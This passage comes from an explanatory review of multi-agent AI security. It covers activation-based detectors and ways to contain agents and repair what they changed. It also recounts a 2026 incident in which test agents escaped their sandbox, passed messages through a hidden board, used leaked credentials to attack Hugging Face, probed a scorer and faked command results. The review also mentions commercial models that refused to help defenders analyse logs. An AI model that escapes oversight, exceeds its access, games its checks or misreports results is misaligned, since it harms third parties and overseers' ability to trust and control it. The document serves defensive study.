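The accuracy figures also depend on how SAIGuard repaired the messages in the tests. It replaced the malicious prompts it detected with harmless ones, and the agents carried on as normal. An operator who finds a forged email has no harmless version to replace it with. All the figures also come from groups under attack, so they don't show how much useful work SAIGuard would obstruct when there is no attack.

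### Reading a model's internal state

Some attacks leave very little for a text-based detector to find. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents have to answer whether hertz measure pitch, and the correct answer is yes. The attacker supplies short passages explaining that pitch perception also depends on context and on the listener. These passages contain no instructions and read like a textbook, but they nudge the agent towards answering no.

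Xu and colleagues' system, AcMAS, uses a model's activations, the numbers inside a language model as it produces text. It takes those from the model's final layer at the last word or word fragment of each response, and compares them with an average from normal work:

divergence = 1 − similarity to the normal average

AcMAS flags the response if the divergence exceeds 0.12. It doesn't need an interaction graph, because it judges each agent separately. It moves a flagged agent's activations back towards the normal average and has the model write the response again, instead of isolating the agent. With the paper's settings, it moves them about 35% of the way at a divergence of 0.20, and all the way at 0.35 or more.

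The researchers ran agents on gpt-oss-20b, an open model, with 0% to 40% of them compromised. They also compared agents that take turns in fixed rounds with agents that act whenever they have work. Graph detectors depend on the rounds because they learn what a group looks like after each agent has had its turn. The next table gives results for disguised prompts on common-sense questions, as percentages.

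| Detector | Caught, fixed rounds | Wrongly flagged, fixed rounds | Caught, no fixed rounds | Wrongly flagged, no fixed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 63 | 30 | 42 | 52 |
| G-Safeguard | 82 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| AcMAS | 95 | 4 | 94 | 5 |

When agents didn't act in fixed rounds, BlindGuard flagged a larger share of the harmless agents than of the harmful ones. Company agents, like those at the invoice firm, usually act when work arrives instead of in fixed rounds. In fixed rounds, G-Safeguard's catch rate averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. That is close to the largest spread possible with that average, so G-Safeguard probably caught nearly every attacker in most runs and almost none in a few.

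Across five attack settings, attacks succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 22% with BlindGuard, 13% with G-Safeguard and 3% with AcMAS. The system produced a final answer in 98% of tasks with AcMAS, compared with 83% with G-Safeguard and 78% with BlindGuard, both of which cut agents off. The difference was greatest when five agents had specialised roles, such as finding documents and selecting evidence, and G-Safeguard reduced the completion rate from 96% to 68%. The completion rate does not measure whether answers are correct, but Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS also restored accuracy almost completely in the three settings where they measured it.

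A false-positive rate of 4% is still high for a large system in which harm is rare. In the earlier example of 6,000 actions an hour, it would mean about 240 false alarms an hour. Each correction would take about a fifth of a second, which is less time than a person would need to review an alarm, but it would alter the output of an agent that had done nothing wrong.

### What the researchers answer to the main objections

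AcMAS can mistake unfamiliar work for an attack because its average of normal behaviour comes from particular tasks. Xu and colleagues confirm that its performance falls on a new kind of work, but report that 50 to 100 examples of normal behaviour are enough to restore it. This is an advantage over graph detectors that need retraining, though someone still has to check that none of the examples contains an attack.

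An attacker who knows about the detector could also gradually shift the normal average. Xu and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the attacker would have to keep supplying carefully designed inputs without setting off an alarm. They suggest updating the average only with responses that the detector classifies as normal. But their method for fixed rounds already does this, and a patient attacker would stay just below the threshold. They leave a proper study of such attacks to future work.

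For agents without fixed rounds, AcMAS never updates the average, so an attacker can't shift it this way. It is unclear how much the lack of updates worsens detection. On a question-answering task in fixed rounds, turning off the updates reduced AcMAS's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.95 to 0.87. But AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same task without fixed rounds, also with no updates.

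The most serious restriction is that AcMAS needs access to a model's activations. Companies that sell access to their models usually return only text, so operators can't use AcMAS on agents that run on those models. Xu and colleagues answer that many organisations also run open models on their own computers and use them for sensitive work. AcMAS could protect the agents that run on these open models, but operators still couldn't use it on a compromised agent elsewhere in the system.

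It is also unclear whether activations would reveal an honest mistake. The invoice firm's payment agent did its own work correctly, sending money to the account in its database as it did every day, so its internal state may well have been normal too.

Several agents can also disguise themselves together. Yang and colleagues describe how two compromised agents might coordinate through messages that look ordinary. A detector that reads the content of those messages can't tell whether the two reached their conclusions independently, and their agreement would make both look more normal by BlindGuard's score.

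### How far to trust the results

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. They left out most of the detectors in this section, which they count as defences, but the problems they found also affect the detectors' results.

Only 13 of the 44 works calculated an attack success rate themselves, and they defined it differently. If an attack misleads one agent out of eight in every run, the success rate is 12.5% counting agents but 100% counting runs. Wang and colleagues count agents. For tool attacks, Shi and colleagues count a case as a success if any agent other than the attacker does what the attacker wanted.

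The next table shows how much this can matter. It gives the success rates that five studies report for tool attacks from the same dataset, InjecAgent, with and without G-Safeguard. Ranges show how results varied across network shapes.

| Study | No defence | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26–48% | 3–4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 85% | 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 68% | 13% |
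| Yan and colleagues | 41–48% | 16–27% |
| Shi and colleagues | 54% | 18% |

Different models explain only some of this variation. Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini agents in randomly connected networks and measured the result after three rounds, but the rate with G-Safeguard was 3% in one study and 13% in the other. G-Safeguard did best in the paper that introduced it, and each of the newer studies found its own system better overall. Every study found that these detectors reduce the success of known attacks, so an operator can reasonably trust that finding. The ranking of the systems is much less certain.

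Yang and colleagues also found that few evaluations tested whether a failure depended on having several agents. A comparison with a single agent would have made sense for 21 of the works, but only six included one. Such a comparison can help an operator choose a defence. If a single agent is just as likely to answer the hertz question wrongly after reading the planted passages, the operator may do better to check the documents that agents read than to analyse the messages between them.

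In 42 of the 44 works, the researchers fixed the set of agents in advance, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents. Wang and colleagues argue that G-Safeguard should cope with changing networks because it worked on network sizes and shapes it had not encountered in training. Their argument is reasonable, but each of those networks started with a fixed group of agents. A newly created agent has no past behaviour for comparison, and an agent that creates several copies of itself can change what counts as normal for the group.

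In most of the tests, the agents also all work on the same question, so disagreement is a useful sign. The invoice firm's agents have different jobs, so the payment agent's messages should differ from the intake agent's even when nothing is wrong. Comparing each agent with its own past behaviour is probably more useful there than comparing it with its neighbours. The intake agent's message about the new bank details might then have stood out, but so would a message about a genuine change, and the firm would still have had to call the supplier to tell them apart.

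## Containing a harmful component and repairing what it changed

Suppose the invoice firm calls its supplier and learns that the new bank details are false. The firm has to stop any more money from leaving and then repair whatever the false details affected. How hard this is depends partly on limits the firm set before the email arrived.

### Limits set in advance

An agent can do only as much damage as its permissions allow. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe a system in which permissions can shrink but never grow when one agent delegates to another:

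permissions for a task = (what the operator allows the receiving agent) ∩ (what the delegating agent may do)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent can use only the permissions that both agents hold (their intersection, written ∩). Suppose a firm lets its payment agent pay suppliers up to €50,000 and its supervising agent authorise up to €10,000. When the supervising agent delegates an invoice, the payment agent can pay at most €10,000. The supervising agent can narrow this further, for example to a single payment of €1,900 to one supplier by Friday.

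Conventional software should enforce these limits, because an agent may misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. In Airlock, a program on each computer checks every delegation, and the agents never hold the passwords for outside services. Financial markets have long used similar controls, such as limits on orders and switches that halt trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic designs for trading agents and found none that described such controls outside the language model.

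Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission again at every important action, because it may have changed since the task began. A fresh check would have stopped the purchasing agent in their earlier example from closing a deal under a spending limit its company had already lowered.

Narrow permissions would not have prevented the forged-email fraud, because the payment agent was paying an expected amount to what looked like a regular supplier. But they could have reduced the loss, for example by capping first payments to a new account at €500.

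Each agent should also have its own credentials. If all five agents share one login, the firm can't cut off a harmful agent without stopping the other four. Outside connections need limits too. The payment agent has to reach the bank but not the rest of the internet. Even a permitted connection can carry unexpected traffic, as when agents in the Hugging Face case built their message board from a software repository they were allowed to use.

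A cap on spending has to cover an agent together with all the agents it starts. Suppose every agent may spend €1,000 and start three more agents. After four generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents, which can spend €121,000 in total. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest platform-wide limits on the number of agents and the resources they use. They also suggest giving each agent a fixed lifespan, so that an agent the operator has forgotten eventually stops.

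New agents can inherit information as well as permissions. *When Child Inherits* (2026) distinguishes agents that receive all of their parent's memory, part of it or none. An agent that receives all of it may start with the false account number in its memory, so it is safer to pass on only what the task requires.

### Responses during a failure

When limits are not enough, the operator can respond in several ways, from holding one message to shutting down a whole group of agents.

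| Response | What triggers it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a message or action | A single suspicious item | Work that is waiting for the item |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated errors or timeouts from one component | Every job that needs the component |
| Read-only mode | Signs of harm that nobody has confirmed | Updates, payments and outgoing messages |
| Quarantine | Good evidence that a component or its output is harmful | The component's legitimate work, and often the work of agents that used its output |
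| Revoking a credential | Theft or misuse of the credential | Every agent that shares the credential |
| Shutdown | An agent that keeps causing harm by other routes | Unfinished jobs, and information held only in the agent's working context |

A hold is easy to reverse, so it suits cases where the evidence of harm is weak. The invoice firm could hold any payment to a changed account until an employee has called the supplier. Each hold needs a deadline and a default outcome, or held items will pile up. Cancelling is the safer default for payments.

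A circuit breaker counts failed calls to a component. After five failures in a row, for example, it might block all calls for a minute, then let one test call through and resume normal service if that succeeds. This stops agents from endlessly retrying a broken tool. But the breaker reacts only to errors, so it would not have blocked the firm's database, which returned the fraudster's account number without any error.

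*Recursive Governance* (2026) applies the idea to networks of agents by also blocking agents that depend on a failed one. In its example of 17 agents, one failure caused six other agents to be blocked, including some with no direct link to the failed agent. Blocking them all may be right if the failed agent's output was false, but it is excessive if the agent merely crashed and its earlier work was sound.

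Quarantine isolates a component but preserves its memory and records for investigators. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also keeps records when an agent is suspended or retired, which it treats as separate states. Its triggers for revoking an agent's credentials include leaks, poisoned memory and unusual calls, as well as routine events such as the end of a task or a change of model.

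A system can revoke an agent's access automatically. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested one that cut off any agent that used a decoy credential. Three attacking agents lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the system served the decoy, and the system denied their 58 later requests. Other agents kept working because each had its own identity. Three captures are too few to estimate how often the system would work. Decoys can also cause false alarms. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key chose the decoy instead and lost its access.

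### Making sure that agents actually stop

A stop command may not stop everything. Suppose that in a single step the payment agent asks a manager to approve a payment and emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The manager might assume that both the payment and the email will wait for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all five that could ask for approval before an action, the request paused only its own branch of the work, so an action like the email could still go ahead.

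Khan also found actions that took effect after an operator had cancelled the run, and others that ran twice when a paused run resumed. When real models controlled the frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model planned the two actions side by side. On ordinary customer-service tasks, however, models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise.

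Khan's remedy is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. Like the gates for data flows, it does not stop an action that bypasses it.

Work can continue after an agent has stopped. If a payment agent has scheduled a transfer for Friday, the bank will make the transfer even if the agent is stopped before then. Zhu and Wang argue in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) that a confirmed cancellation, a stopped process or a revoked credential doesn't prove that an agent's authority has ended. Queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials the agent passed to others may remain.

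One proposed method retires the original authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and then blocks its use wherever an action could take effect. In tests, a scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the authority. It failed when the system also blocked the action at its destination. The method reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never treats a timeout as success.

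Shutdown also has to reach every agent that the stopped agent started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal down from each agent to its descendants, but an agent that has lost contact won't receive it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a safeguard in which parents regularly prove that they are still running, and their descendants' credentials expire if the proofs stop. An orphaned agent that takes 30 actions an hour could take two or three more actions before a five-minute credential expires, or 240 before an eight-hour one does.

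Stopping all the descendants can be excessive if one of them also works for another department. Zhu and Wang would let such an agent continue only after its work has been formally placed under the other department's permission.

The system should also have rules about which agents may stop others. *When Child Inherits* proposes that an agent may stop only the agents it started, except for the top agent, which may stop any agent. Without such a rule, a corrupted agent could shut down the agents that check its work. The exception gives the top agent a lot of power, so the operator needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on any agent.

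### How much of the system to stop

Stopping only the faulty agent often fails because other agents have already used its output, while stopping everything wastes healthy work. Zhan and colleagues measured this trade-off in workflows of seven agents spread over three sites. They planted a false output, raised an alarm, and counted a run as clean if no protected action relying on the false output took effect after the alarm. They compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building them. The last column gives the median share of at-risk healthy work that the system completed without redoing it.

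| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Block the faulty output (A2A) | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Cancel every agent (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to a checkpoint and rerun (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Full quarantine (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Selective cut (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Both versions of Airlock follow the provenance graph forwards from the false output. Full quarantine pauses every agent that used that output and blocks their outgoing actions. At the invoice firm, this would probably pause all five agents, since each handled the false account number or relied on a message about it.

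The selective version looks for the set of blocks that interrupts the least work while leaving no route from an affected agent to a protected action. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut. At the invoice firm, it might block only payments to that one supplier. Airlock counts a block only if it can arrive in time:

time now + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action

Airlock's usual settings are 50 milliseconds for the allowance and 400 for the delay, so a block may not stop an action due in 300 milliseconds. The software then has to find a block elsewhere on the route.

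The selective cut's advantage over full quarantine is less certain than it appears in the table. In matched runs the difference averaged only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The cut was clearly better when affected agents kept starting new harmful tasks. It preserved 100% of the healthy work, compared with 54% under full quarantine, though this comparison covered only ten runs.

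A selective cut also protects only what the operator has chosen to protect. In one test, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted schedule. The cut stopped the assistant's wrong lamp commands, but after a late alarm it let through about 33 answers based on the schedule, because the researchers had classed answers as unprotected. Full quarantine let through none, so a company whose agents advise customers might prefer it.

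These tests favoured Airlock because every alarm was correct and identified the true source. Most agents in the main tests also followed fixed scripts instead of running on language models. But in a further test by Zhan and colleagues, language models controlled real lamps and posted announcements, and Airlock again prevented every wrong action after the alarm.

### Speed and the cost of false alarms

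In the earlier spreading model with R = 2, containment after three rounds leaves 15 components affected, and containment after six leaves 127. Slowing the spread can therefore be worthwhile even before anyone has found the source. Halving each agent's contacts would reduce R to 1 and the expected total after six rounds from 127 to 7.

Automated responses may be the only ones fast enough. In the smart-home test, seven wrong lamp commands had typically taken effect by the time a late alarm was raised. Another 13 could still be prevented, but the first was due 7.6 seconds after the alarm. A person would hardly have had time to open the alarm by then, whereas Airlock's stop orders reached even the busiest site within about 2.3 seconds in 99% of cases.

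Airlock's speed depends on its records arriving promptly. When Zhan and colleagues spread a larger workflow over as many as 63 simulated sites, the central program fell behind, by 52 to 91 seconds at the largest size. Only 1 of the 22 runs in these tests was clean.

Acting quickly means acting on weaker evidence, so the operator has to weigh the harm that a response could prevent against the cost of a false alarm. A simple rule is to respond if

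p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, H is the harm that the response would still prevent and C is the cost of responding for no reason. This is the same as responding when p is greater than C/(C + H).

Suppose an alarm concerns an €18,000 payment. Holding the payment for a day would cost the firm €50 if the alarm were false, so the hold is worthwhile if the probability p that the alarm is true exceeds about 0.3%. Stopping all five agents for a day would cost €20,000, which is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 53%. If one alarm in 60 is true (about 1.7%), as in the earlier example of staged monitoring, the firm should hold the payment but keep its agents running.

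H changes over time. It is zero once money can't be recovered, and it grows while a fault is spreading. If cases double each round and each affected record costs €100 to repair, waiting from round three to round four costs €1,600, and from round six to round seven €12,800. An operator will rarely know these figures precisely, so the rule is more useful for comparing responses than for setting an exact threshold.

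Read-only mode is a useful compromise while someone investigates. The agents can still look things up and prepare work, but they can't change shared records, send messages outside the firm or make payments. If the alarm is false, the firm loses some time but can still carry out the work its agents prepared. But read-only mode doesn't correct what the agents have already read, and employees may still act on wrong answers.

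### Finding what the fault changed

Stopping the intake agent would not correct the supplier's record or any copies of it, or bring back the money already paid.

In the smart-home test, containment did little to correct the assistant's corrupted memory. Zhan and colleagues tried 11 strategies, including doing nothing, in a total of 55 runs with a late alarm. The assistant gave no correct answers after the alarm in any run, because the corrupted schedule was already in its conversation memory.

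Yang and colleagues divide recovery into finding everything that derives from the fault, revoking permissions that other agents inherited, repairing the affected data, and checking that the repair worked. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

The operator can find the affected data by following the provenance graph forwards from the fault. This tends to flag too much, since a conclusion may rest partly on the false record and partly on good evidence. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore keep any conclusion that also has at least one unaffected source. They acknowledge that this check is lenient. For example, it would keep a travel plan with a false budget if a sound source supported the destination.

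The same check could fail at the invoice firm. The checking agent based its report on the database entry and the invoice, both of which came from the email. If the firm traced the damage only from the database entry, the invoice would look like independent support and the firm would keep the report. The firm would have to trace the damage from the email instead.

Missing links in the record also hide damage. A text search for the false account number can find copies that the graph misses, but it can't find a summary that describes the supplier's details only as "up to date", so the firm needs to use both methods.

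### Restoring, compensating and checking

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's data from an earlier time. Restoring one from before the forged email would remove the false account number, but it would also remove every legitimate change since then. If the firm makes 40 changes a day, that is 600 changes over three working weeks. Reversing only the false entry would be better, and it is easy if the firm logged the value that the entry replaced. Checkpoints suit short jobs, or damage so widespread that nobody can separate it from good data.

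Rerunning work from a checkpoint can repeat actions in the outside world. In the LangGraph tests, Zhan and colleagues counted 111 repeated tasks and 25 repeated outside actions. At the invoice firm, a rerun might pay a supplier twice. If each payment has a unique identifier, the bank can recognise and reject the duplicate.

Restoring a database doesn't change what agents have already read. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that a false belief can remain in a model's working context after its source is gone. If an agent has used the false number, the firm should therefore restart it without its old context.

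The firm needs to establish the status of each job that was under way when the agents stopped. *HearthNet* (2026), a system for coordinating agents in smart homes, classifies interrupted tasks as confirmed, in progress or blocked. It reissues a task in progress only if a working agent can do it and receives a new permission, and it rejects commands that rely on outdated records. For payments, the firm should also ask the bank whether any transfer in progress went through.

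Some actions can't be undone, only compensated for. The firm can ask the bank to recall the money, and it can pay the real supplier and correct its accounts. It should correct the database before it tells the payment agent to pay the supplier, or the money will go to the fraudster again.

Finally, the firm has to check its repairs against evidence that the fault could not have affected, such as a phone number it held before the email arrived. It can also process test invoices with a simulated bank, but a few successful tests are weak evidence that the repairs worked. If a leftover copy of the false number would misdirect one payment in four, three test payments would all look correct 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). The firm would need 11 tests to have at least a 95% chance of noticing the problem.

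### Tests of memory repair and inherited permissions

Agents are fairly good at removing false memories but often damage sound ones in the process. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one example, a document contains temporary payment instructions that expire on 30 June. The agent stores them without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

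After successfully planting such memories, the researchers asked the agents to repair them. An average of 86% of repair attempts removed or neutralised the harmful memory, but only 56% also kept all the harmless memories they were supposed to preserve. An operator who counted only removals would greatly overestimate how well the repair had worked.

Results varied widely even with the same model and memory system. GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system made a complete repair in 93% of cases in the OpenClaw software, but in only 24% in another program, Hermes. Each case ran only once per combination. The agents also received a general request that didn't identify the false memory, so an operator who knows what to remove would probably do better.

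The rollback method of Wang and colleagues starts once the false memories are known. It deletes them, quarantines unsupported memories derived from them, and reruns only the steps that affect the answer. In 150 test cases, it corrected the failed answer 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a language model that planned the repair itself. It also kept every harmless memory and made about 42% fewer model calls.

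When agents reused the repaired memory, the failure returned in 27% of cases with the rollback method and 12% with the language model's repair. Rerunning less work saves money but can leave traces of the fault behind. When the fault is a false bank account, most firms should accept the extra cost of a broader repair.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories instead of deleting them, and reports that a group of agents under attack completed 93% of its tasks with this method. The method might suit a doubtful preference, which the agent can recover if it turns out to be sound. It is a poor way to treat a false account number, which can misdirect a payment as long as agents can retrieve it.

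There is also some evidence that repair works better than cutting agents off. Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard, which repairs a fault at its source, with a version that only removed the harmful parts. The system withstood malicious prompts on 83% of tasks with repair and 77% with removal. For poisoned memories, the figures were 93% and 85%. All the scores are multiples of 1/60, so each test probably had 60 tasks, and the gaps are only four or five tasks.

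Tests of inherited permissions are even more limited. Airlock's built-in checks detected 35 of 36 runs in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit, usually within about a fifth of a second. But detecting a forbidden request is easier than withdrawing permissions that have already spread. Zhu and Wang tested withdrawal directly and got the expected result in all 17 cases, but the cases were scripted and involved no real outside services. Yang and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

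### Rehearsing a failure

An operator can test its containment by injecting faults into a copy of the system. Reid and colleagues suggest making agents unavailable, corrupting their intermediate results, delaying responses and having tools contradict each other. The operator then observes whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

The invoice firm could plant false bank details for an invented supplier and connect the copy to a simulated bank. It should measure how long its staff take to hold the payment and how much unaffected work they interrupt. It could also test recovery by planting the false number in 20 places across records, memories and summaries. If the staff found only 17, the three places they missed would show where the firm's records were incomplete.

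A rehearsal can easily make the task too simple. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected faults into pipelines of different lengths and found that they usually spread further in longer ones. When a language model directed the work in a seven-stage pipeline, the spread was smaller by a factor of about 5.5. But the test gave the model the correct value from an earlier stage, and *OrchestraBench* attributes most of the improvement to this help. In the invoice firm's rehearsal, staff should not know in advance which supplier is false.

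Some rehearsals should disable part of the response, for example by making the central control program unreachable or choosing a time when the usual reviewer is away. A rehearsal will also show whether the people on duty really have the authority to stop agents and are willing to use it.

### When the harmful agent belongs to someone else

An operator can't shut down another organisation's agent or repair its memory, but it can refuse the agent's messages, revoke any credentials it issued to the agent and pause work that relied on the agent's output. Reid and colleagues note that a platform can ban an agent, as AI Village eventually did with o3 after o3 had spread false information for months. A ban applies only on the platform that imposes it.

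Sometimes an operator has to withdraw its own authorisation without disrupting anyone else's, for example when a delivery company's agent works for both the invoice firm and another customer. *VERA* (2026) describes a way to revoke a single delegation across organisations while leaving active any agent that has another valid authorisation. Other organisations can confirm the change from signed records they already hold. This only works if all of them agree in advance on a compatible record format.

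Even then, the firm may be unable to confirm that its authority has ended everywhere. Zhu and Wang's method has to return an inconclusive result if an outside service offers no reliable way to check or block pending actions. Permissions that expire within minutes are a useful fallback because they don't need the other organisation's cooperation, but they can't cancel a request that a service has already accepted.

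Recovery depends even more on cooperation. If the delivery company's agent has copied the false account number, the invoice firm can send a correction but can't check whether the agent has applied it. A contract can require each company to name someone who can stop its agents at any hour, keep the relevant logs and confirm repairs by a deadline. It should also settle who pays for the damage, because a company that expects to pay may be slow to admit its agent was at fault.

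## What operators saw and missed in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to contain OpenAI agents that had left a test OpenAI was running, without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI later published a technical report that lists the warnings it had received over the previous two months, so the case is unusually good evidence of how an operator can receive warnings and still miss a failure.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, did most of the damage. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

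All the agents could reach an internal repository of software packages, which they used to leave each other messages and to get past the network isolation. They then entered Hugging Face using login details that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models or datasets.

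### The signals in order

The last column gives the number of days from the first day in each row to 20 July, when OpenAI recognised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time | What they did | Days to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and a message board grew from it | Nobody OpenAI mentions | – | 69 |
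| About 26 May | Agents used the board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Nothing OpenAI mentions | 55 |
| 27 June | An alarm reported a port sweep, a search for open services on the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and the board, but advised that the test could continue | 23 |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the repository and it failed | Incident responders | Took it offline, found that agents had administrator access, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | 16 |
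| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | – | – | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new board | Nobody OpenAI mentions | – | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Cut off their access on 13 July | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected | 4 |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual use of credentials in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the tests | 1 |
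| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents | 0 |

The detection delay was nine days if the first harmful act was the break-in, but 68 days if it was an agent's use of a Hugging Face user's exposed login on 13 May to search for a missing file. On 26 May other agents used six such logins to create content on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it was unauthorised. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the delay at a week or more, before OpenAI had published its full report.

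The time between a warning and the break-in matters more for prevention. OpenAI had 46 days to act after the internal team's observation in May, 14 days after the port-sweep alarm and a week after the outage.

### Alarms that nobody connected

The responders on 27 June understood more than the table shows. They worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the test continue. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal when an agent's assigned task is hacking.

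Eight days later, the people leading the outage response did not know about the board. At least two groups of employees had seen it by then, but the information had not reached the people who had to decide whether the tests could safely restart.

The responders treated the outage as an attack on one piece of software, so they fixed the vulnerability, removed the credentials that agents shared and rebuilt the repository. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. If the leaders had known that agents were cooperating across separate tests, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would do it again.

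The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new board, where they wrote messages as folder names. Rebuilding the repository could not have fully removed the cause, because part of the cause was in the model. OpenAI had trained the model while the earlier board existed, and its later review found that agents shared data without permission more often as training went on.

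Detection had largely worked until 7 July. OpenAI had the alarms and a correct diagnosis, but nobody connected them. After the restart, detection failed too. OpenAI describes no alarm between 7 and 19 July, although agents had internet access for 11 of those days. The company already used monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

Warnings are easier to connect in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alarms its responders handled that summer, and a port sweep may have been one of hundreds. This is a better excuse for the May observation than for the June alarm, which responders had already investigated and understood. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and went slightly further in a post published the same day, saying they should have.

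### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's software passes security data to a language model that separates real warnings from everyday noise. The company says it discovered the attack by correlating several signals. The agents had been in its systems for about two and a half days when it did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

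That was faster than OpenAI but slower than the agents. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours, between Saturday afternoon and Sunday morning. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that add up to about 12,700 actions from 11 to 13 July, 91% of them on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

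To investigate the attack, Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident, which seems sensible for any operator that relies on AI to read its logs.

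OpenAI found out partly by luck. The alarm on 19 July concerned a new attack on OpenAI's own research systems, and it would not have occurred if the agents involved had left those systems alone. OpenAI considers this attack separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on a different unreleased model and regained administrator access with a secret key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Agents had stolen such a key on 13 July, but OpenAI mentions no alarm at the time.

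The response that day was also too slow. A monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials for that tool. Responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside storage account. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and one exchange was enough to connect it. The companies had also been in contact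 on 17 July, but OpenAI had asked only as a worried customer.

### What the agents' own records contained

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the new board joined the attack, according to METR. Any of the 1,200 could have witnessed it, but Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and that none did.

Several agents refused to take part. In its reasoning, one called the others' access to Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Refusals like this could help an operator, because an agent that explains why it is declining also describes what the others are doing. A monitor reading that explanation could have raised an alarm even if every participant had concealed its purpose. In fact, most participants concealed little, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway.

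METR concluded, probably rightly, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, though OpenAI mostly describes their aim as stealing answers. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The two organisations also appear to disagree about how far an operator can trust the records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the system display a false result for a command. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited the stored log, since an accurate log of what a tool returned can still mislead its reader if the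 agent has interfered with the tool. The false results that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

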